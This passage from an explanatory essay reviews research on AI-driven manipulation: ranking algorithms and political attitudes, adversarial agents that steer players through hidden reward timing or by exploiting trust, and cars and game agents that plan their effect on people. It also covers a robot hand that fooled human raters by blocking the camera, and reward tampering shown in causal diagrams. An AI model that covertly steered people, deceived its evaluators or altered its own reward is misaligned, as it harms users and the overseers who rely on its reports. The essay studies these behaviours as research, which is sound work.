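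The direction matches what the ranked feed showed people. Posts that the researchers' software classed as conservative made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more posts by political activists.

Among the 3,759 people who had started on the ranked tab, moving to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, whereas a reversal of the ranked tab's effect would have moved it in the liberal direction. This group was three times as large as the group that had started on the chronological tab, so the researchers would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

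The experiments with Meta also found no detectable change in political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, mentions another experiment from the same collaboration that reduced reshared content and also did not change attitudes.

On the imitation YouTube, slanted recommendations changed what people watched much more than their policy views. Liu and colleagues measured those views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the third experiment, slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Almost all the other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving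 one step on every five-point question.

The choice of the first video did have a slight effect on moderates when the recommendations that followed were slanted. The estimated effect was two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect, which suggests that the method was sensitive enough. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed fixed sequences of videos to 1,032 people to test the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which a system leads people to ever more extreme material. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level.

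Haroon and colleagues followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and found that nudges led them to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Exposure | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | 15 to 30 minutes | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Feelings about opponents moved by about 2 degrees |
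| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | About 7 weeks | Opinions became more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | Up to 3 months | None detected |

Short exposure may explain the YouTube results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that half an hour of videos cannot show what years of viewing would do, but they also point out that many persuasion experiments find effects after much less. The median exposure was 101 seconds in the studies they reviewed from one journal. Exposure time alone also doesn't explain the pattern across experiments, since one week of fewer hostile posts had a detectable effect and up to three months without ranking did not.

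The contrast between switching a ranking on and switching it off may explain more. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who were moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who follow an activist they found through the ranking will keep seeing that activist's posts after they turn the ranking off. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological tabs would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the ranked tab than for those who had not.

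If this is correct, experiments that switch off a ranking people have used for years measure only the part of its influence that disappears within weeks. The chronological feed would also not be a neutral baseline, because earlier rankings influenced whom people follow. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025) offers some independent evidence that follows matter, since it found that changing whom people followed affected what they knew and believed.

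However, the evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological tab. Of those who were moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the others, a difference of about ten people. People who had chosen the chronological tab may also have been unusual. They were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but it could not account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

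Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of opponents are too settled to change within weeks, whereas views on a current event shift more easily. An experiment that asks only about those partisan attitudes could miss a change in people's views on current events.

A platform can change its ranked feed while researchers are studying it. Before and after the 2020 election, Meta introduced temporary emergency measures against misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced the amount of misinformation in the ranked feed, which served as the control condition in Guess and colleagues' experiment. Their criticism mainly concerns the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content without the ranking, which may not be true in normal times. It also applies to the null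 result on attitudes. If the ranked feed was milder than usual, switching it off would have made less difference. In that case, the experiment did not test whether the usual ranking changes attitudes. Independent studies could have the same problem, because a platform may change its algorithm without telling anyone.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose a ranking rewards angry posts, so users write more of them, and this makes all users 5 degrees colder towards their opponents. The ranking also puts the angriest posts first, which makes people with the ranked feed another degree colder. An experiment that moves some people to a chronological feed would measure an effect of 1 degree, because both groups see the additional angry posts. Milli and colleagues make this point about Guess and colleagues' experiment and acknowledge that their own audit has the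 same limitation.

Finally, most of these outcomes are survey answers. People may report what they think researchers want to hear, although this is less likely when they haven't noticed the treatment. Gauthier and colleagues' participants knew which tab they were using. They probably could not have guessed that the researchers would find a shift towards conservative opinions, but their opinion of the tab could have affected their answers about how much they used X.

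### Do people want what the ranking selects?

Under the earlier definition, manipulation can be incentivized influence that a person would not endorse. Researchers who audit feeds gather evidence about this by asking people what they want to see.

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. People rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the service, even though people said they wanted its political tweets less.

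The researchers also simulated a feed that put the tweets people said they wanted first. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, mostly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference would match people's wishes better but might still reinforce their existing views. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get different results.

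*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with people's general values. In September and October 2024, 715 US users reported how important they found 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model estimated which of these values each post expressed. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the values that matter more to a person tend to be more prominent in her feed.

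Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 (interval 0.28 to 0.32). The values that the ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with people's own, at −0.15 (−0.17 to −0.13). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a preregistered replication, the correlation was still negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Participants thought the ranking matched their values better than it did, which suggests that they did not fully understand how it selected posts.

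A weakness of both audits is that people may say in a survey that they want calm, informative posts because that is how they like to see themselves, while their clicks may reflect what they really enjoy. But the gap between their answers and their clicks is at least evidence that what people engage with on a real platform differs from what they endorse, as models of inconsistent preferences assume.

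### From an effect to a learned incentive

None of these studies shows that a recommender learned to change people because the change raised engagement. Suppose a feed makes its users more hostile to the other party. A ranker that optimises only for immediate engagement could cause this by accident, because angry posts get replies. An operator could cause it by writing a rule that favours certain accounts. Or the system could have learned that hostile users come back more often and begun selecting posts that make users hostile. A survey of the users would give the same results in all three cases.

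The shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X could have any of these causes. The ranking increased people's use of the service and made their opinions more conservative, but the experiment does not show that the change in opinions contributed to the increase in use. Conservative posts may have attracted more reactions, or the company may have favoured them. The researchers note that effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

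Twitter's ranking also favoured the right under earlier owners. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly 2 million accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the same research found no evidence that the ranking amplified politically extreme groups. Because the ranking favoured the right before the current owner took over, that owner's preferences are less likely to explain the whole tilt, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. It measured only what people saw, not whether their views changed.

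To show that a system has learned to make people hostile, researchers would first need evidence that becoming hostile makes users engage more later. The existing evidence covers only engagement with posts. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about political opponents attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but this is a correlation, and the role of the platforms' algorithms remained unclear. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Neither study measured whether people who have become more hostile then use the service more.

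Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people's reactions to posts affect what they see later. Posts that users liked or reposted tended to match their values. Posts they replied to matched less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X's ranking gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so arguing with posts may lead it to show people more posts they object to.

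The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. It also rests on only about 65 replies, 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded. Even if the loop exists, a myopic ranker could produce it without any plan to change anyone.

The audits support the more limited claim made earlier, that a myopic ranker can manipulate what people do in the moment without changing their lasting preferences. For example, X's ranker favours posts that people are likely to reply to, so it can show someone a post they would rather not have seen and draw an angry reply.

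The experiments also show that a system can influence people without having an incentive to do so. Piccardi and colleagues' extension had no engagement score to raise, yet it changed how people felt about their opponents. A ranker could also have a strong incentive to change opinions but fail because people are hard to persuade, and an experiment would then find no effect. The comparison of planning horizons proposed earlier could help to distinguish incentives from effects, but independent researchers cannot run it. They can rearrange posts in a browser or pay people to use another tab, but only the platform can retrain its ranker.

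## Steering people through rewards and movement alone

Laboratory games avoid two problems in research on feeds. Researchers can train the system themselves, so they know exactly what it gains by influencing people. The games also contain no posts, so the effect can't come from arguments written by people. The systems in these experiments act only by giving small rewards, ordering shapes on a screen, repaying money, or moving a car or a game character.

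### Training an adversary on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, built programs that steer people's choices in simple games. They call such a program an adversary. Their method has four steps:

1. They gathered records of people playing a game with no adversary involved.
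2. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has received so far, to predict each person's next choice. Its inputs were the person's previous choices, the rewards that followed and what the screen showed. They call this network the learner model.
3. They froze the learner model and trained a reinforcement-learning agent against it. The agent decided which rewards or shapes the simulated player got, and it earned a reward of its own when the simulated player behaved as the researchers wanted.
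4. They ran the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three games, the learner model followed each person's choices and updated its summary, which the adversary used to pick its next action.

Training the learner model means minimizing

L = −Σ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made, and the sum covers all choices by all players. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.5 adds about 0.69.

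The learner model was necessary because the adversary needed far more practice than volunteers could provide. In the first game, training ran for up to 900,000 iterations. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the networks trained on human data were tiny, with between 3 and 10 units. The researchers kept them small partly because an adversary may treat people in ways that never occurred in the original records, and a larger model's predictions could go badly wrong in those cases.

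| Game | What the adversary controlled | People whose data trained the model | People who faced the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which choices earn a reward | 484 | 157 |
| Pressing a key or holding back | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner repays | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) |

### Equal rewards that looked unequal

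In the first game, a person repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face means the choice earned a one-cent reward, and a sad face means it did not. Before each choice, the adversary decides for each square whether choosing it would earn the reward. Its goal is to make the person choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square during the game. Once a square had received 25, the software blocked any more, and if a square was running short near the end, the software assigned it a reward on every remaining trial. Without this rule, the adversary could have succeeded trivially by rewarding only the target. The rule also made the game a better test of manipulation, because the adversary could succeed only through the timing of rewards rather than by paying people more for one option,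 which is an open incentive like overtime pay.

People chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the real players may have differed from the people whose data trained the model.

The adversary could exploit the fact that people see the result only for the square they choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it places the target square's 25 rewards on trials where a participant has an 80% chance of choosing the target, so she collects about 20 of them. It places the other square's 25 rewards on trials where she has only a 10% chance of choosing that square, so she collects about 2.5. If she chooses the target on 70 of 100 trials, she is rewarded about 29% of the time when she chooses it and about 8% of the time when she chooses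 the other square. She would have good reason to think the target was better, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

Simulations against the learner model showed several tactics of this kind:

- The adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled on it, the adversary "burned" the other square's rewards by assigning them when the player was unlikely to look.
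- After the opening run, it rewarded the target only some of the time. This barely changed the player's choices and saved rewards for later.
- If the player tried the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to draw the player back.
- Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded attempt at the other square. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square immediately afterwards, when the player had just left it.

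These are tactics that worked on the model, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not separately test how much each one contributed with people.

The experiment shows that a system can manipulate people without producing any language. The adversary had an incentive to influence people, because its score rose each time they chose the target. The influence was also covert, because its success depended on rewards they never saw. The adversary's behaviour therefore meets the definition of manipulation. The game had written instructions, but they did not favour the target.

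Much of the adversary's effect may have come from controlling the evidence people saw, rather than from exploiting irrationality. Dezfouli and colleagues compare its strategies to traditional cognitive biases and say that they can lead to irrational choices, but a careful person who tracked her results would also conclude that the target gave better rewards. A news feed could control evidence in a similar way by showing only the stories that support one conclusion.

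### Why an adversary needs data about its target

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to exploit Q-learning, the algorithm that learned to polarize simulated users. They trained a learner model on choices generated by 1,000 Q-learning programs, then trained the adversary against that model. The adversary got the Q-learning programs to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

Its strategy was quite different from the one that worked on people. During the first half of the game, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other square none. This was enough to keep the programs' probability of choosing the target at around 70% to 80%. Towards the end, it assigned the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to offset them.

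The researchers then swapped the adversaries in simulations. The one built for people got only 55.2% against the model of Q-learning, and the one built for Q-learning got 58.1% against the model of people. Since 50% means no influence, each adversary had less than a third of the effect of the one built for that opponent.

The reason is probably that the two learners respond differently to unrewarded choices. Q-learning updates its estimate of a square only after choosing it, so its estimate of a square with a poor record can stay low for a long time. The adversary could therefore save most of its rewards for later. The human-trained model sometimes alternated between the squares, and an adversary that times its rewards to fit this pattern would gain little from that timing against a learner that doesn't alternate.

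Being good at manipulating learners in general therefore did not automatically make the adversary good at manipulating people. It also needed records of human behaviour, but records of 484 people playing a simple game were enough. Nobody had been trying to steer those players, so the records contained no examples of manipulation.

### Causing mistakes and exploiting trust

The second game tests how well people can hold back a response. A player sees 350 shapes in quick succession and should press the space bar for the common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for the rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appears in 35 trials, or 10% of the total. The adversary could control only when those trials occurred.

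It also had no information about the individual player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on the learner model's average behaviour, and it then produced a sequence without observing how anyone responded. People made an average of 11.7 errors with this sequence, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the rare shapes came at random.

The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes on them. It could not put them all there, because people would then have expected them and stayed alert. However, the researchers collected the random-order data first, to train the model, and do not describe assigning people randomly to the random-order and adversarial conditions. Differences between the groups might therefore explain some of the increase.

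The third game has ten rounds. In each, an investor receives 20 units of money and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. The investors were people and the trustee was the adversary, which could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum.

In the original data, people generally invested more after receiving a larger share back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings exploited this pattern by repaying generously in the early rounds, cutting repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returning nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage larger investments.

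For example, suppose she sends 4 units, which become 12, and the adversary returns 9. She ends the round with 25 units, 5 more than if she had kept everything, while the adversary keeps 3. If she later sends 16 units, which become 48, and the adversary returns nothing, she has 4 units left. The adversary gave up 9 units in the early repayment. Because investments triple, it recovers that amount if its generosity makes her invest only 3 units more in a round where it repays nothing. A recommender that gives up clicks today for more clicks later follows a plan with the same structure.

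Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible. It repaid more, people invested more over time, and the gap in earnings shrank. When someone invested 10 units, it returned roughly a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20. The game and the training method were the same for both adversaries, so the difference between exploitation and cooperation came from the score the researchers chose.

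### Can anyone predict who is susceptible?

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues claim they can identify susceptible people before any manipulation begins. They appear to have reanalyzed data from Dezfouli and colleagues, because their work concerns adversarial reinforcement-learning agents in the same two-option and key-pressing games. But neither of the paper's two published abstracts gives the source of its data. Both abstracts are listed under the same title on the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning website, without a conference track or workshop.

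George and colleagues replaced the learner model with a recurrent network of only four units, small enough to inspect, and looked for its fixed points. If the network repeatedly receives the same input, such as the player choosing the left square and getting no reward, its predicted preference eventually settles at a value, which is the fixed point for that input.

For one square, this value rose from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing the square again, then after repeated failure the player would choose it again about 44% of the time in ordinary play and 75% under the adversary. If this was the target square, that would fit the tactic of rewarding it only some of the time.

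The two abstracts differ on how widespread the change was. According to one, adversaries reshaped the whole pattern of fixed points, but in the other, George and colleagues report that only specific parts changed. In the game with two squares, the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved, while those for rewarded choices did not change significantly.

The claim about susceptibility rests on a correlation of −0.60 between a person's fixed point at baseline and how strongly the adversary affected them. This correlation accounts for 36% of the variation between people. George and colleagues also classify 36% of people as resistant and say that these people were close to indifferent at baseline.

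Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If susceptibility was measured as the change from a person's baseline, and the adversary brought everyone to roughly the same final preference, then people who began further away would show a larger change. The slope relating change to baseline would be close to −1, and the reported slope is −0.86. In that case, a person's baseline would still predict how far they move, but the correlation would not be evidence of a trait that makes some people easier to manipulate.

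If the data do come from Dezfouli and colleagues, the baseline is also a problem. In the game with two squares, they trained the learner model on one group of people and tested the adversary on another, so they did not record the test group playing without an adversary. George and colleagues would have needed another way to estimate what those people were like beforehand.

George and colleagues propose using their method to audit real services. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate a fixed point and flag users whose fixed points had drifted outside the normal range. Defining that range would require records of people nobody was steering, and a service that has always optimized its rewards may have none. A user's fixed point could also drift for ordinary reasons, such as a change in what she needs from the service.

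### Cars that plan for their effect on drivers

A self-driving car can influence another driver through its position on the road. Traditional planning software predicts where other cars will go and keeps the car out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead had the car predict how a driver would respond to each possible manoeuvre, then choose the manoeuvre with the best result for itself. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the calculation.

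The car's plan is u_R and the driver's is u_H. The driver's best response is the plan that maximizes her own reward R_H, given what the car does:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(u_R, u_H)

The researchers estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded driving to a reward that would explain it. The car then chooses the plan that maximizes its reward R_R, taking her response into account. To improve a plan, it calculates how a small change in that plan would affect its reward:

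dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

The last term is the direct effect of the car's own movement, and the product before it is the indirect effect through the driver's response. A car that modeled the driver as a moving obstacle would leave out this product, so it would have no incentive to influence her.

The difficult part is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, which measures how much the driver's response changes when the car's plan changes. At her best response, a small change in her own plan no longer improves her reward, so the derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

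∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the speed of a car that has merged in front of her. If her reward is −(u_H − 30)² − (u_H − u_R)², where u_H is her speed and u_R is the other car's, the formula gives 0.5, so each metre per second that the car slows down lowers her speed by half a metre per second. At u_R = 20, she drives at 25.

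Sadigh tested the method with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, it also included a term for the desired effect on the driver. There were three situations:

- To slow the driver down, the car merged in front of her.
- To make her move left or right, it straddled two lanes so that she would use the third.
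- To let her cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly.

The car found these manoeuvres by optimizing its reward, without anyone programming them. Drivers responded in the intended direction in all three situations, but their speed and position did not match the predictions exactly, because real people do not behave quite as the model assumes.

In a later version of the research, the car also probed drivers to find out what they were like. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver will let it through. The car is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. If it considers her equally likely to be attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If her reaction makes it 90% sure that she is attentive, its uncertainty falls to about 0.47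 bits.

Whether these cars manipulate drivers depends on the manoeuvre. A driver who brakes when a car pulls in front of her may not know that it did so to slow her down. If she would object to being slowed, the influence is also unendorsed. Backing up at an intersection is closer to an open signal, since most drivers would understand it as an invitation to go first and welcome it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents the aim of such research as influencing drivers towards safer outcomes, but the same calculation works for any effect that someone can write into the car's reward.

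### A game partner that learned from recordings

The car relied on a model in which drivers choose sensibly. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who make poor choices because they lack information or coordinate badly with a partner. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook soup together. Each player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with an object, but cannot send messages through these actions.

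Their agent learned entirely from recordings of people playing with each other, which for the first experiment were 25 games of 1,200 steps. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring, for instance by doubling the reward when the human partner delivered the soup. The agent therefore had to influence its partner to score well, although no recording showed anyone succeeding at this.

The agent found a strategy by combining parts of different recorded games. In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it on a counter. In others, a player saw a plate nearby, picked it up and served the soup. Q-learning gives a high value to serving the soup. It passes that value back to the earlier situation, in which a plate lies next to the partner, and then to the action of putting the plate there. In one game with a person, the agent moved a plate close to its partner and went to fetch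 more ingredients. The partner dropped an onion and served the soup.

Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the recordings. An agent that cannot experiment might otherwise overestimate an action that nobody has tried and never discover the error. With ten people as partners, the agent scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players and one trained against copies of software players.

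In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, and the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent behaviour. When she headed for the onions, it stood in her way until she turned to the tomatoes, then went back to cooking.

To check whether the agent scored higher simply because it cooked well on its own, the researchers paired each program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the program did. All the programs then scored about the same, so the agent's advantage with people seems to have come from changing what those people did. Scores were also much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which suggests that partners changed their behaviour during the game.

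Leaving a plate beside a partner is a different kind of influence from blocking her path. She can ignore the plate, and may be glad of it. If her path is blocked, she can see the obstacle and may resent it, though she would probably accept it if she knew how the task was scored. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective would steer people just as readily towards a worse result.

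The most important finding about data is that Hong and colleagues' agent never had to experiment on people while it was learning. It learned to influence them from recordings of movement that contained no successful example of doing so, whereas language models may pick up manipulation from examples in their training text.

### What happens when people catch on

All these systems depend on predicting how people will respond, and people can change their responses. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people repeatedly encounter the same kind of self-driving car. The car planned much as Sadigh's did and was rewarded for slowing the other driver down without a collision.

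Each participant met the self-driving car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. These ten first practised without the self-driving car until they consistently reached expert scores, so that later improvement would not simply reflect better driving.

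The car's influence faded in both groups. By the final encounters, online participants had learned to ignore the car and yielded less often than at the start. The drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid it, and they travelled further along the road than at first. The roundabout was a partial exception, since online participants rarely yielded there even in the beginning, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

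Sagheb and colleagues attribute this to the car's fixed model of people. The model predicted that a driver would slow down every time the car merged, however often it had already done so. They propose a model with two levels. The first represents a driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the second the rules by which she changes strategy. If the car's behaviour gradually alters those rules, a planner using this model can account for the change.

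In tests of the new approach, 11 people interacted with a drone and 20 drove a simulated car. Over more than 25 encounters, the approach maintained influence better than earlier methods did. Adapting therefore gives people some protection against a simple optimizer, but less against one that predicts how they will adapt.

People may also find it harder to adapt when the influence is less visible. A driver sees the car cut in front of her each time and can learn not to brake. In the game with two squares, a player never sees the rewards she missed. To discover the trick, she would have to choose the other square when the adversary predicted she wouldn't. But the game was too short to show whether people would eventually have noticed.

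### Small stakes and unusual control

The people in these experiments had little at stake. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each smiley face. In the earlier example, the player would collect about 22.5 rewards under the adversary, compared with 25 if she chose at random. Being manipulated would cost her about 2.5 cents, so she has little reason to check whether something is wrong. The stakes were somewhat higher in the trust game, where an investor who kept everything for ten rounds would earn two dollars.

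People also started with no reason to prefer one square to the other. The field experiments on feeds concerned political opinions, which people may hold strongly and share with friends. An adversary that moves someone from 50% to 70% on an arbitrary choice might have no effect on her vote. Driving matters more to people, but the drivers in these studies used simulators, where they lost points for a collision. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of how drivers interact with a self-driving car at intersections, used virtual reality.

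The adversary in the game with two squares also controlled all the evidence about which square gave rewards. Few real systems have that much control. Someone who suspects an app is steering her can ask a friend, try a competitor, or stop using the app. The key-pressing game is informative because its adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. It still seems to have caused more mistakes, although only about two more in 350 trials.

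In other ways, a company would have an easier task. It would not have to give every option the same number of rewards, so it could combine hidden timing with larger rewards for the behaviour it wants. It could also do without a learner model, because a service with millions of daily users could quickly collect the data that Dezfouli and colleagues had to simulate. Services that already control points, bonuses and the timing of tasks, such as mobile games and apps for drivers, are probably the closest to these games.

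In a press release, CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". "Theoretical" fits the experiments better, because they show that the method works in three small games. It is still unknown whether it would work on decisions that people care about.

It is also unknown whether the influence lasts. Dezfouli and colleagues measured what people chose during the game and report no later test. Hong and colleagues use "long-term" influence to mean that a partner keeps to a new strategy within a game of 400 steps. A player who favours the left square because it seems more rewarding has changed her estimate of the squares, but not necessarily what she values, and she might drop the habit as soon as the rewards were no longer manipulated.

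Researchers could test this cheaply by inviting players back a week later, giving both squares the same visible chance of a reward, and counting how often they still chose the old target.

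## When an agent gains by influencing the person who rewards it

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They had people judge short video clips of its attempts instead of writing a reward function. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

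The adversaries in the laboratory games raised their scores by changing what players did, while the robot hand did so by changing what people believed it had done.

### How a rater's mistake becomes the robot's habit

The hand's training relied on a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe for other simulated robots and for video games. Its steps run side by side:

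1. The agent acts, and the software cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person compares two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its estimates to fit her choices.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to raise the predicted reward.

If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, it expects her to prefer the first with probability

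e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. Whenever her choices differ from the predictions, training moves the estimates towards her choices.

Suppose the hand happens to stop in front of the object in an early clip. The rater thinks it is holding the object and prefers that clip. The predictor learns to reproduce her judgements, including the mistaken ones, so it gives a higher reward to that position, and the agent moves the hand there more often. The agent doesn't need to represent the rater, her eyesight or her beliefs for this to happen.

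Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this does not help with a mistake that recurs whenever the hand blocks the view. For their own robot tasks, they told raters to judge only "events you actually witness in the clip". The instruction is sensible, but it means that whatever the camera misses cannot affect the reward.

By the definition adopted earlier, the hand manipulated its raters. Blocking their view raised its reward only because they didn't realize what was happening. The hand used no words, and nothing in the training method suggests that it planned to deceive anyone.

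### Drawing what an agent can influence

Researchers use diagrams to find incentives like this before an agent has learned to act on them. The simplest is a causal graph, in which nodes stand for things that can vary and arrows for direct influence. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a farm where the season affects both the rain and how long a sprinkler runs, and both the rain and the sprinkler make the pavement slippery.

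A directed path follows the arrows in one direction, such as season → sprinkler → slipperiness. No directed path leads from the sprinkler to the rain. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may guess that the season is dry and rain unlikely, but turning the sprinkler on doesn't make rain less likely. An agent's incentives depend on what its actions can cause, and therefore on directed paths rather than mere correlations.

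A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal graph. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show the information available to the agent when it decides.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these diagrams with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. If A₁ is the agent's first action, S₂ the resulting state of the grid and R₂ the reward for that state, the diagram contains the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. This is what the designer wants, because the agent can raise its reward only by moving the rocks and diamonds.

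In a second version, the agent can also change how the software calculates its reward:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent steps on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds, but the software starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the settings. Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock:

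| What the agent does | Reward it receives per step | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Sets both values to +1 and brings both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the third option. The diagram now has a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where Θ₂ stands for the settings after the first action. The agent can raise its reward through this path without doing anything useful.

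### What a path can and cannot show

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. "Instrumental" means that the agent would influence the variable in order to get reward.

An agent can gain by influencing the variable only if such a path exists, but the path doesn't guarantee a gain, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If the software already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing the settings, although the path would still be there. The simulated centrist user described earlier is similar, because no recommendation could raise his later clicks.

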